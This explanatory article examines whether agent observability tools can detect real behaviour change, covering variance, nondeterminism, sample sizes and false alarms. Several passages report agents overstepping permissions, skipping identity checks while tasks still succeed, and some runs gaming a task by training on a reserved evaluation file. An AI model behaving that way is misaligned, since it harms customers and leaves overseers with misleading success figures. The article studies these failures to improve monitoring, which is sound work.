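# Can agent observability tools tell whether a deployed agent's behaviour has meaningfully changed over time?

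## What counts as a meaningful change in an agent's behaviour?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps, calling tools (a database query, a payment, an email) and reading the results before taking the next step. Companies leave agents running for months in customer service, software development and office administration. In that time, the provider may replace the model, colleagues may edit the agent's instructions, the systems it calls may be updated, and customers may start asking for different things. Companies use observability tools to find out whether the agent still works as it did when somebody last checked. These tools record what the agent did and use the record to produce measures, dashboards and alerts. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) lists LangSmith, Langfuse, Arize AI and Maxim AI as examples, and reports that the checks developers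 make while reading these records rarely become automatic tests.

Whether an observability tool can detect a change in an agent's behaviour depends on what counts as a change. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, the American standards institute, and based on three workshops and 87 papers, describes the field's common terminology as nascent. Its list of gaps and barriers includes setting a baseline, choosing how large a deviation should trigger a review, and detecting drift at all.

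### A refund agent and one of its traces

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that handles refunds, using a model from an outside provider. The harness is all the software that turns the model into an agent: the system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before every conversation), the tool definitions, the settings, the code that selects what stays in the model's limited context, and the control flow that passes tool calls out and results back. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and harness together. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, formalises this idea by defining an agent as a prompt, a set of tools, a model and orchestration logic. Strictly speaking, the shop has a different agent if any of these four changes.

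A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and that she wants her money back. One attempt by the agent at one task like this is a run. It might go as follows, with tool names mostly borrowed from a refund example in the guide by Anthropic:

1. The model calls `look_up_order`. The tool returns a kettle, $48, delivered nine days ago.
2. The model calls `verify_identity` with the email address and postcode that the customer gave. Both match.
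3. The model calls `fetch_policy`, which returns the shop's rule: refunds within 30 days, and up to $100 without a human's approval.
4. The model calls `process_refund` for $48 and gets a payment reference back.
5. The model calls `send_confirmation` and tells the customer that the money will arrive within five days.

A trace is the recorded sequence of model calls, tool calls and results, also called a "transcript" or "trajectory". An observability tool usually stores timings and costs with it. The trace is separate from the outcome. If the agent tells a customer that it has refunded her, the trace contains that statement, but the outcome is whether the refund exists in the payment system.

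### Behaviour as a distribution

If the same agent gets the same message tomorrow, it may read the policy before it checks the identity, ask for a photograph of the kettle, or refuse. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and a small early difference can lead to different tool calls later. A request about a cracked kettle can therefore produce a range of traces, some more likely than others. Bhardwaj writes this as τ ~ A(x), where the trace τ is one draw from the probability distribution that agent A produces on input x. Behaviour means this distribution of traces across a stated set of tasks.

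A single odd run does not show that an agent's behaviour has changed. Suppose a refund agent has always skipped the identity check in one run out of 300. A week with 300 refunds will then contain at least one such run about 63% of the time, even if nobody has changed the system. The trace may be good evidence of a fault that should be fixed, but the fault could have been there since launch.

A success rate gives limited information about the distribution of an agent's behaviour. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, note that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random equally often. Suppose a fifth of the refund agent's requests are for gift orders. A version that fails on all of those and nothing else scores 80%, as does a version that fails at random on a fifth of all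 requests. The researchers therefore measure the consistency of outcomes separately from the consistency of the path, which they split into which actions the agent takes and in what order.

### What can alter it, and who would know

| What changes | Example in the refund agent | Who controls it | What the shop knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights and serving | The provider releases a new version, or runs the old one on different hardware | The provider; the shop only chooses which model to request | New versions usually come with an announcement; changes in serving may not |
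| Reasoning settings | How much the model may reason before it calls a tool | The shop if it fixes the setting, otherwise the provider's default applies | Its own setting, though a default can move |
| System prompt | A manager adds "resolve cases quickly" | The shop, or a vendor who sold it the finished agent | Everything, if the team keeps old versions |
| Tools and their data | The payment company renames a field; a colleague edits the returns policy | Partly the shop, partly its suppliers | Part of it |
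| Stored memory | Notes that the agent keeps from earlier cases | The agent writes them, under rules that the shop sets | Little, unless someone reads them |
| Requests | More gift returns after Christmas | Customers | Only what has already arrived |

The shop has less control over this than it might think. Rao and colleagues cite the observation that developers, hosts and providers each have only part of the information needed for monitoring, and participants in their workshop said it was a strain to keep up with vendors' rapid releases.

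Memory is a difficult case because it can change without a software release. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes two ways this can happen. Repeated summarising loses detail each time, so an agent's notes gradually drift from the original facts. An agent can also store a convoluted workaround for a simple call and keep using it after it is no longer needed. For example, if the identity service timed out one afternoon and the refund agent noted that an order number would do instead, the agent could keep accepting order numbers for months, with no entry in the shop's log of software changes.

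Requests belong in the table because they alter the traces that accumulate in the tool. They do not alter behaviour as defined above, which holds the set of tasks fixed. (Memory blurs the line a little, because unusual requests leave unusual notes.)

### Three questions inside the word "drift"

People who sell or study agent monitoring use "drift" for nearly all kinds of change. Mirza, an IBM consultant, uses it in *Agentic drift* to cover model updates, shifting training data and changing business contexts. It helps to ask separately whether the data have changed by more than run-to-run variation would produce, whether the agent or the traffic caused the change, and whether the change matters to the people who rely on the agent. Statistics can answer the first question. Finding the cause requires a comparison that holds the requests constant, or at least adjusts for them. Whether the change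 matters depends on what the business owes its customers and what losses it can tolerate, which cannot be determined from traces, however many there are.

A change in wording can be real and caused by the agent, yet require no action. For example, after a model update an agent might stop writing "Your refund of $48 is on its way" and start writing "I have refunded $48 to your card". A program that compares texts would flag this within a day. Mirza describes a similar case, in which an agent reports five active incidents in Houston in six different phrasings and a test that requires an exact match fails nearly all of them.

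Now suppose that the update leads the agent to skip `verify_identity`. The shop then gives refunds to anyone who has somebody else's order number, yet every figure on a typical dashboard stays flat or improves. Honest customers still get their refunds, so the success rate holds steady, or rises slightly because nobody gets stuck on a mistyped postcode. The average run also becomes quicker and cheaper.

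Agents often complete a task while breaking the rules for how to do it. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) ran 14 models through 47 simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient obtain care, and used software to check every action against the permissions and evidence the agent held at that moment. Of the 921 runs that reached all the required outcomes, 254 (28%) broke a procedural rule, including 164 in which the agent lacked a permission it needed. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) used simulated airline and retail customers, a setting closer to the refund agent's, and found violations in 27–78% of reported successes. That range deserves more caution because it covers three models and a language model did the grading.

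Some violations are less serious than a skipped identity check, however. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 traces with perfect outcome scores from an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But one type of violation it describes, with 449 instances, was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which breaks the protocol but often harms nobody. All three studies measured agents at one point in time. They show that an agent's behaviour could change in harmful ways while its success rate stays the same, but they didn't measure how often this happens in deployed agents.

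A change can also be only apparent. Say the refund agent succeeds on 90% of simple returns and 60% of disputed ones. The dashboard shows the average weighted by the task mix, that is, by the share of each kind of request:

overall rate = (share simple × 0.90) + (share disputed × 0.60)

In October, disputes make up 20% of requests and the overall rate is 84%. In January, they make up half and the rate is 75%. The rate falls nine points because the mix of requests has changed, while the agent handles each kind of request exactly as well as before. The shop may still want to act, since more customers are leaving unhappy, but rolling back the last prompt edit would not help.

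Faulty test software can produce the same illusion. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a case from Buleandra, an Anthropic engineer, in which a newer model scored better than its predecessor partly because it habitually added row limits to its database queries, which happened to avoid a defect in the test software. Much of the improvement disappeared once Buleandra fixed the defect, although the model's habit was real.

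### Interval, significance, power and the smallest change worth catching

Four ideas from ordinary statistics recur in everything that follows.

A confidence interval is the range of true values that are reasonably consistent with the results of a limited number of runs. If the shop tries the refund agent 50 times and 45 runs succeed, the observed success rate is 90%, and the 95% interval, by Bhardwaj's calculation, is about 79% to 96%. With 200 runs and the same observed rate, the interval narrows to about 85% to 93%. The 95% means that if the method were used many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals it produced would contain the true rate.

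Significance tests limit false alarms. They estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if nothing had changed, and the gap is called significant if that probability is below a limit, by convention 5%. At that limit, a dashboard that tests 20 measures every week will raise one false alarm a week on average even if the agent stays the same.

Power is the probability that a comparison flags a real change of a given size. With 50 runs before and 50 after, a test at the 5% limit detects a fall from 90% to 80% less than half the time. A result of "no significant change" from a low-power comparison therefore gives the shop very little evidence that behaviour has stayed the same. Assuming that it has is probably the easiest mistake to make when a dashboard shows no alerts.

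The minimum effect of interest is the smallest change that the operator would act on. If a shop's agent handles 100,000 refunds a month, a drop in its success rate from 90% to 89.5% is statistically clear, but the shop still has to decide whether failing 500 more customers a month justifies a week of an engineer's time. The threshold should differ between measures. A shop that ignores a half-point drop in success rate might treat any rise in skipped identity checks as urgent. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide the danger of an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic in the remaining 1%.

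Bhardwaj combines significance, power and the minimum effect into a rule for deciding whether an agent has got worse. The verdict is "fail" if the drop in the pass rate is statistically significant and at least as large as the minimum effect. It is "pass" if there is no significant drop and the comparison had enough power to detect a drop that large. Otherwise, it is "inconclusive". This third verdict is the most useful because most monitoring displays cannot show it.

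Comparisons can be inconclusive more often than people expect. Vasudevan and colleagues ran each model three times on each of their 47 cases, 141 runs in all, and the 95% intervals still had a median width of 22 points. The best model passed every check in 52.5% of runs, but it was not significantly better than the next five, the lowest of which did so in 44.0%. The intervals are wide partly because three runs on one case resemble each other, so they provide less information than three runs on separate cases.

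### Weeks and sessions

From here on, drift means change across days or weeks. Many papers use the word for change within a single conversation, which we call in-session drift. Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, describes coding agents that lose track of constraints the user set earlier in a long session and repeat mistakes the user has already flagged. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) gives an exact definition, in which drift begins at step d if, up to that point, the run matches at least one sequence of steps that would be faithful to the task, and over the remainder it matches none of them. The agent may return to sensible steps for a while and then leave them again. In the shop, in-session drift would be the agent approving $180 after a customer argues for forty messages, although it read the $100 limit near the start.

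*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) covers both senses, using a baseline of the first 20 interactions and sequences that represent 3 to 18 months of use. It reports a fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6%, but this result comes from a simulation, so it is not evidence of how deployed agents change over time.

An agent can drift badly within a session without having changed over time. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents that overstep their permissions during multi-step tool use, and repeated the experiment four times. Each model's overall rate barely moved between repetitions (a standard deviation below 0.02), and tasks that went wrong once went wrong in roughly 83–86% of attempts. A fault that regular belongs in the baseline for the agent's behaviour, and drift over weeks would be a rise in its frequency on the same tasks. The weekly count can also rise with no change to the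 model or the harness if customers begin to hold longer conversations, because more of those conversations will reach the point at which the agent loses its instructions.

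## How much does an unchanged agent vary from run to run?

To tell whether its agent has changed, a company needs to know how much the agent's results vary when nobody has altered anything. For coding agents, scores often vary by several percentage points. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested 12 combinations of three models, two harnesses and two randomness settings. They ran each combination ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which automated tests decide whether the agent's repair works, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

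The variation comes from how the model samples words, the servers that run it, the machine the agent works on, and the tools the agent calls.

### Random choice of words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature T above 0, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the refund agent's next token is either "look", with a probability of 60%, or "check", with 40%. A temperature of 1 keeps those probabilities, and 0.2 changes them to 88% and 12%. At 0, the software always picks the most likely token, which here is "look".

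Users cannot always make an agent more repeatable by setting its temperature to zero. Rabanser and colleagues note that reasoning models, which write out intermediate thoughts before they answer, do not let users set the temperature. A temperature of zero can also make an agent worse. In one of the harnesses that Bjarnason and colleagues used, a coding model called DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Its scores varied just as much at both settings, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1.0 percentage point.

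### Why temperature zero does not remove the variation

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, whereas subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model performs a huge number of sums for every token, and when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is more probable.

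Thinking Machines Lab argues that the order of addition changes in ordinary text generation because servers process many customers' requests together in batches of varying size, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. A refund request can therefore get a slightly different calculation at a busy hour than at a quiet one, even though no other customer's text enters into it. If the server receives exactly the same set of requests, the calculation repeats exactly. The lab therefore rejects the common explanation that the order changes because a graphics chip works on many parts of a sum at once and the parts finish unpredictably.

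To measure the effect, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab replaced the routines responsible with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The replacements were slower. In a test with a smaller model, the fastest repeatable version took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26.

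SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, now has a repeatable mode that builds on this work, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. A company that hosts its own model can turn this mode on. The shop in our example buys access from a provider, so it can't control how the provider's servers run the model.

### Time limits and machine resources

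The computing resources available to a coding agent affect how often it succeeds. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a test on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Anthropic kept the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same and varied only the machine resources, across six settings. At the strictest setting, the system killed a task as soon as it exceeded its recommended resources, and infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of attempts. With no cap, errors fell to 0.5% and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

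Fewer crashes explain only part of that gain. When Anthropic tripled the recommended resources, errors fell to 2.1%, but the success rate did not change by more than chance would produce, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. With resources beyond that level, errors fell by another 1.6 points, but success rose by almost 4. The extra success came from agents being able to use methods that needed a lot of memory. On one statistics task, for example, some models start by installing a large collection of standard packages. Under a tight limit, the machine runs out of memory before the agent has written any of its solution.

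The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need fewer resources. Five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points (227 problems, ten attempts at each). A refund agent needs even less, so time limits probably matter more to it. If the payment service is slow, a call that normally succeeds may time out. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, but did not measure this formally. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to recalibrate its time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, and reports fewer timeouts and less noise than in version 3.0.

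### Tools and websites that return different results

The same request can also lead to different actions because the agent's tools return different data. If a customer asks about her kettle, `look_up_order` may return "in transit" on Monday and "delivered" on Tuesday. Temporary differences like this, or like changes in the order of search results, count as run-to-run variation, but a permanently renamed field is a change to the agent's tools.

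Even test environments that are supposed to stay fixed can shift in this way. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re describe how these environments drift when the outside software they depend on changes. They found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and scores rose by up to 12 points after they fixed those tasks. The defects included poor instructions and faulty checks, so drift accounts for an unknown part of the increase.

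It is hard to say how much variation live tools add. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on GAIA, a set of general research questions run with live web access, and on τ-bench, a customer-service simulation with no outside access. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest this is because GAIA's tasks are more open-ended, but the live web may also be a reason. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) found large differences between runs even with all network access blocked except the connection to the model.

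### How one early difference grows

The model generates each step from the run so far, including its earlier output and tool results. Once two runs differ by a single token, the model computes the probabilities of all later tokens from different text.

Bjarnason and colleagues traced two runs of a Qwen3 model at temperature 0, where the task was to add a function to Django, a framework for building websites. The runs matched for 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run guessed a file path and searched only that file. It found the right file but inserted the code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second run searched the whole directory, looked at more of the code, and solved the task. The example shows how a small difference can lead to a different tool call and then to a different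 outcome, though later rounding differences may also have affected the result.

Runs usually diverge early. For DeepSWE-preview, the median pair of runs first differed at token 5 at the normal temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0. Both points fall within the first 1% of the run.

This suggests that longer tasks should produce more variable results. If each step carried a 2% chance of an error that the agent never recovered from, 18% of ten-step runs and 64% of fifty-step runs would contain one. Real agents do recover from some errors, though, and many differences are harmless. The refund agent can read the policy before or after it checks the identity and still pay the same $48. The evidence on harder tasks is mixed. Rabanser and colleagues found that as GAIA tasks got harder, success became steadily more consistent for some models and steadily less consistent for others. A model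 that fails every hard task is perfectly consistent. But for most models, cost and effort became less predictable on hard tasks.

### Fifty-two runs of the same task

In a September 2026 study, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka paired three agents with two open-weight models (models that anyone can download), GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, and ran each pairing 52 times on the same task. The agent received a working program that predicts whether a flight will leave late, and had to improve it. The score was the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The original program scored 0.715.

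The averages of the six agent-model pairings were at most 0.0095 apart. Within a typical pairing, the standard deviation from run to run was 0.0107, so chance affected a single run's result more than the choice of agent and model did. The researchers also calculated that if someone compared two agents on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker one would come out ahead in 28–44% of possible draws, depending on the pair.

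Replacing GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3 raised the average by 0.0091, a clear improvement with about 150 runs of each model. But the smaller model still did better in 28% of comparisons between single runs, so a team that checked the change with one run of each model would get its direction wrong that often.

Some of the variation came from rare runs that took a different approach. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, for instance by training the program on a file reserved for evaluation. They produced the seven highest scores in the study. The exact numbers won't carry over to a refund agent, because they come from one machine-learning task, but a rare shortcut could distort a shop's weekly figures in the same way.

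### Success at least once and success every time

Two measures describe what repeated attempts at a task produce. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, then:

- the chance of at least one success in k attempts, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- the chance of success in all k attempts, called pass^k, is pᵏ

If an agent solves a task 80% of the time, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is pass@5 = 1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97%, and the chance that all five succeed is pass^5 = 0.8⁵ = 33%. Pass@5 suits a programmer who can run an agent five times and keep a repair that passes the tests. The refund shop needs pass^5 because each refund has to be right on the first attempt. If five customers send requests of this kind, the agent has only a one-in-three chance of handling all of them correctly.

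In practice, p is unknown, so researchers estimate both measures from recorded attempts. If an agent succeeds in eight of ten attempts, they estimate pass^5 by counting the groups of five attempts that contain only successes. There are 56 such groups out of a possible 252, which gives an estimate of 22%. An estimate from one sample of ten can differ a lot from the true 33%, but the average over many such samples approaches it. For a whole set of tasks, researchers average the estimates for each task.

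Rabanser and colleagues use another measure, outcome consistency, which is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. These measures separate the two versions of the refund agent from the previous section that both succeed 80% of the time:

| Version of the refund agent | Average success | At least one of five | All five | Outcome consistency |
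|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on every gift order (a fifth of requests) and nothing else | 80% | 80% | 80% | 1.00 |
| Fails at random on a fifth of all requests | 80% | 99.97% | 33% | 0.36 |

If an update turned the first version into the second, a chart of the success rate would stay flat, but staff who had learned to handle gift orders themselves would now face failures they could not predict.

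Real agents with similar averages can differ in this way. In one harness that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts. Devstral-2, another coding model, also averaged about 35% in that harness at temperature 0, but solved about 60% at least once. A single agent's average can also stay stable while the tasks it solves change a lot between runs. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of a GPT-4 agent whose scores stayed between 17.3% and 18.7%, although 32.7% of the tasks were solved in at least one run.

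Average accuracy can also change while consistency barely does. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.795. For the newer model, Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 79.5% and 0.829. GPT-5.5 solves many more of the 26 tasks but is only slightly more likely to give the same result twice. For both models, the mix of actions varied less from run to run than their order did. Rabanser and colleagues found this pattern across the agents they tested and call it "what but not when".

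### Variation between tasks and within a task

An agent's results differ partly because some tasks are harder than others and partly because the same task can go either way. For a single attempt at a randomly chosen task, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) splits exactly into these two parts. If pᵢ is the success rate on task i and p̄ is the average across tasks:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

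The first term on the right is variation within tasks, and the second is variation between them. Both versions of the refund agent have a total variation of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. All of it is between tasks for the version that always fails on gift orders, and within tasks for the version that fails at random.

The split matters because rerunning the same tasks removes the variation between tasks. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in the simpler of the two harnesses that Bjarnason and colleagues used, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points across repeated runs of the same 500 tasks. The formula implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 points if each run had used 500 new tasks of the same kind. A probe set, a fixed collection of tasks that a team runs repeatedly, would therefore have halved the noise in this case. Live traffic contains both kinds of variation because it brings new requests every week.

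Variation within tasks is also uneven. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of one coding agent whose overall quality score averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. Of the 32 test cases, 15 passed every time, one failed every time and 16 gave mixed results. The 15 cases that always passed are especially useful for monitoring, because a failure in one of them is more surprising than a failure in a case that often fails. However, five passes in a row are weak evidence that a case is steady, since a case with a true success rate of 90% would pass all five runs 59% of the time.

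### Comparing an agent with itself

In an A/B test, a company compares two versions of a product. In an A/A comparison, it compares one version with itself. Any difference it finds is false, so the exercise shows how large a false difference can be. The refund shop could do it as follows:

1. Keep the model, prompt, tools and settings fixed, and restore the agent's stored memory to the same state before every run.
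2. Run the probe set twice, with as many runs each time as the shop plans to use in real comparisons.
3. Compute every measure on the dashboard for both batches and record the differences.
4. Repeat this many times, and find the difference that only one pair of batches in 20 exceeds.

The shop would then treat a later difference as a possible change only if it was larger than that limit. Each measure needs its own limit, because cost may vary much more than the success rate.

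The ten repeats by Bjarnason and colleagues can serve as an A/A comparison. One unchanged agent scored 28.8% in its worst run and 32.4% in its best, so someone who compared only those two runs would have reported a 3.6-point improvement. Across the 12 combinations, the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. With that standard deviation, two full benchmark runs by the same agent would differ by more than about 4.2 points one time in 20.

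With small batches, differences due to chance can be larger than real ones. At the typical spread that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured, two averages of three runs each could differ by up to 0.017 without the gap being unusual. That is nearly twice the real gain they found from the larger model.

A/A comparisons reveal little about rare events. If the refund agent skips the identity check in one run out of 300, a batch of 200 runs will contain no skipped checks about half the time. Two batches might contain zero and one, or zero and zero, and the shop could learn little from either result about how many to expect next month.

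Variation also depends on when the runs happen. Two batches started within the same hour share server load and the state of the web, both of which change between March and June. An A/A comparison from a single afternoon will therefore set the limit too low. Anthropic recommends running public coding evaluations at several times and on several days to average out this kind of noise, and the same schedule would make an A/A comparison more realistic.

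But a longer schedule gives the provider more time to change something. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed their agent versions and model names, but they point out that the software, load and routing behind a hosted model can still change at any moment. If a silent update fell in the middle of the shop's A/A period, the shop would mistake its effect for ordinary variation and set the limit too high. To guard against this, the shop can split its runs by date and check whether the earlier and later halves differ by more than random halves do. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka split their GLM-5.3 runs by date, the two averages agreed to four decimal places. That was partly luck, because chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.001 with that many runs. The runs also covered only two days, while a company would want to compare its agent over months.

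## How many runs does it take to detect a change?

The number of runs a company needs depends mostly on how small a change it wants to catch. If an agent's success rate falls from 93% to 71%, about 44 runs before the change and 44 after it will usually reveal the fall. Detecting a fall from 80% to 77% takes about 2,900 runs before the change and 2,900 after it.

These figures come from a standard formula for comparing two success rates:

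n = (z for significance + z for power)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of runs of each version, p₁ is the success rate before the change and p₂ is the rate after it. The z values come from the bell curve and set the two error rates. For a 5% chance of a false alarm, counting changes in either direction, z is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, it is 0.84. Their sum, squared, is 7.85. For a fall from 90% to 80%, the calculation goes as follows:

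1. The variance of a single run is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 before the change and 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 after it, which adds up to 0.25.
2. The difference between the rates is 0.10, and its square is 0.01.
3. The answer is 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200 runs of each version.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the underlying method for tests of language models, treating the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible tasks. It adds the variances of two separate scores to find the uncertainty of the difference between them, and the formula above follows from this.

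| Change in the agent | Runs of each version at 80% power | At 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| Success falls from 93% to 71% | 44 | 59 |
| Success falls from 90% to 80% | about 200 | about 260 |
| Success falls from 80% to 77% | about 2,900 | about 3,900 |
| Skipped identity checks rise from 1 in 300 runs to 3 in 300 | about 2,300 | about 3,100 |

The fall from 93% to 71% is an example from Bhardwaj, who imagines a ticket-routing agent that gets worse within two days because the provider has silently updated the model. A team could catch that with an afternoon of testing. Smaller changes take many more runs to detect, because halving the difference quadruples the number needed. For the refund shop, a tripling of skipped identity checks is much more serious than a three-point dip in success, but it takes nearly as many runs to detect because skipped checks are rare in both periods.

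The shop needs fewer new runs if it has kept a baseline. With 1,000 stored runs of the old version, it needs about 135 new runs to detect a fall from 90% to 80%. A perfectly known baseline would only reduce that to about 126. The stored runs have to cover the same kinds of task under similar conditions, or differences in server load and time limits will also affect the comparison.

### Running both versions on the same tasks

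The formula assumes that each version gets its own random selection of tasks. If the shop gives both versions the same tasks, most of the variation between tasks no longer affects the comparison. Miller recommends this paired design, in which the analyst calculates the difference between the versions on each task and averages those differences. It helps most when both versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, which is likely when one is an edited copy of the other.

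In Miller's formula for the paired design, n is the number of shared tasks:

n = (z for significance + z for power)² × (ω² + σ₁²/K₁ + σ₂²/K₂) / δ²

Here, δ is the difference to detect, K is the number of times each version runs each task, and σ² is the average variance within a task, with one value for each version. ω² measures how much the effect of the change varies across tasks. It is zero if a new prompt lowers the success rate by three points on every task, and larger if the prompt sharply lowers the success rate on a few tasks and doesn't affect the rest.

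Bjarnason and colleagues' results for Devstral-2 show how much pairing can reduce the number of tasks needed. They imply that variance within tasks is about 0.06, out of a total of 0.23. To detect a three-point fall, a team would need about 4,100 tasks for each version if the versions ran on separate tasks. If both versions ran on the same tasks, it would need roughly 1,000 if the fall were spread evenly across them, or about 1,300 if the fall came from 3% of the tasks switching from certain success to certain failure.

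Miller's worked example should give 727 questions for detecting a three-point difference, not the 969 he reports. He assumes that each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and that the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the paired difference is then 1/12, but he uses 1/9.

Even that figure is too low for agents, because the example sets σ², the within-question variance, to zero. A researcher can do this for some multiple-choice tests by using the exact probability the model gives to the right answer, but no such probability is available for an agent that acts over many steps. With the variance of 1/6 that Miller uses elsewhere, the requirement rises to about 3,600 questions if each model answers each question once. Ten answers per question would reduce it to about 1,000 questions but increase the number of runs of each version from about 3,600 to about 10,000.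 If the shop has plenty of tasks to choose from, running a new task is more useful than repeating an old one.

Pairing requires a probe set or replayed requests, because only one version of the agent answers each request in live traffic.

### Repeated runs of one task

Suppose the shop runs 20 refund tasks ten times each. It has 200 runs, but it doesn't have 200 independent pieces of evidence about refunds in general. If the agent always fails on gift orders, nine more runs of each gift order will only confirm the first result. The effective number of independent tasks is:

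effective number = total runs / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of runs per task, and ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between tasks. The 200 runs are equivalent to one run on each of 20 separate tasks for the refund agent that always fails on gift orders (ρ = 1), and 200 separate tasks for the agent that fails at random (ρ = 0). Based on Devstral-2's figures, ρ is about 0.74, so 200 runs would be equivalent to about 26 separate tasks.

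Miller describes the same problem in tests that ask several questions about one text. He corrects for it with clustered standard errors, which account for the similarity between results in the same group. In DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the uncorrected one. The test is therefore about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. Live traffic has clusters too, for example when one customer writes five times about the same parcel.

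The repeats do count in full if the shop only wants to know whether the agent has changed on those 20 tasks. This is often the right question for a fixed probe set, and running each task ten times gives a much better answer than running it once. But the shop can't extend that answer to requests that the probe set doesn't represent. It should also check that each repeat is a new run, because Bhardwaj warns that some providers store responses and reuse them for identical inputs, so ten "runs" may be ten copies of one result.

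### False alarms from looking often

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. If the shop tests fresh data once a week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%, even if the agent never changes. If it tests 20 independent dashboard measures each week, the chance of at least one false alarm in any one week is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

The yearly figure drops to about 63% if the shop compares every week with one fixed baseline the same size as a week's data. This isn't much of an improvement, since the risk is lower only because false alarms come in clusters. If the baseline period happened to be unusually good, ordinary weeks will keep looking like a decline.

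An engineer can also raise the false-alarm rate by adding runs to a single comparison, checking after each batch, and stopping as soon as the result is significant. The rate is about 14% with five evenly spaced checks and about 19% with ten.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 measures, each result must reach a significance level of 0.25%. At that level, detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 370 runs of each version instead of 200. To keep the risk of any false alarm at 5% across 20 measures and 52 weeks, the shop would need about 600 runs a week, plus a baseline of the same size.

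Bhardwaj uses Holm's method, which gives the same protection and misses fewer real changes. The analyst sorts the p-values (the probabilities that chance alone would produce gaps at least this large) from smallest to largest. With 20 measures, the smallest must be at or below 5%/20 = 0.25%, the next at or below 5%/19 = 0.263%, and so on until one fails. If the smallest passes and the second-smallest is 0.26%, the second measure counts as changed under Holm's method but not under the simpler correction. Both methods work even when the measures are related, as cost and duration usually are.

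### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

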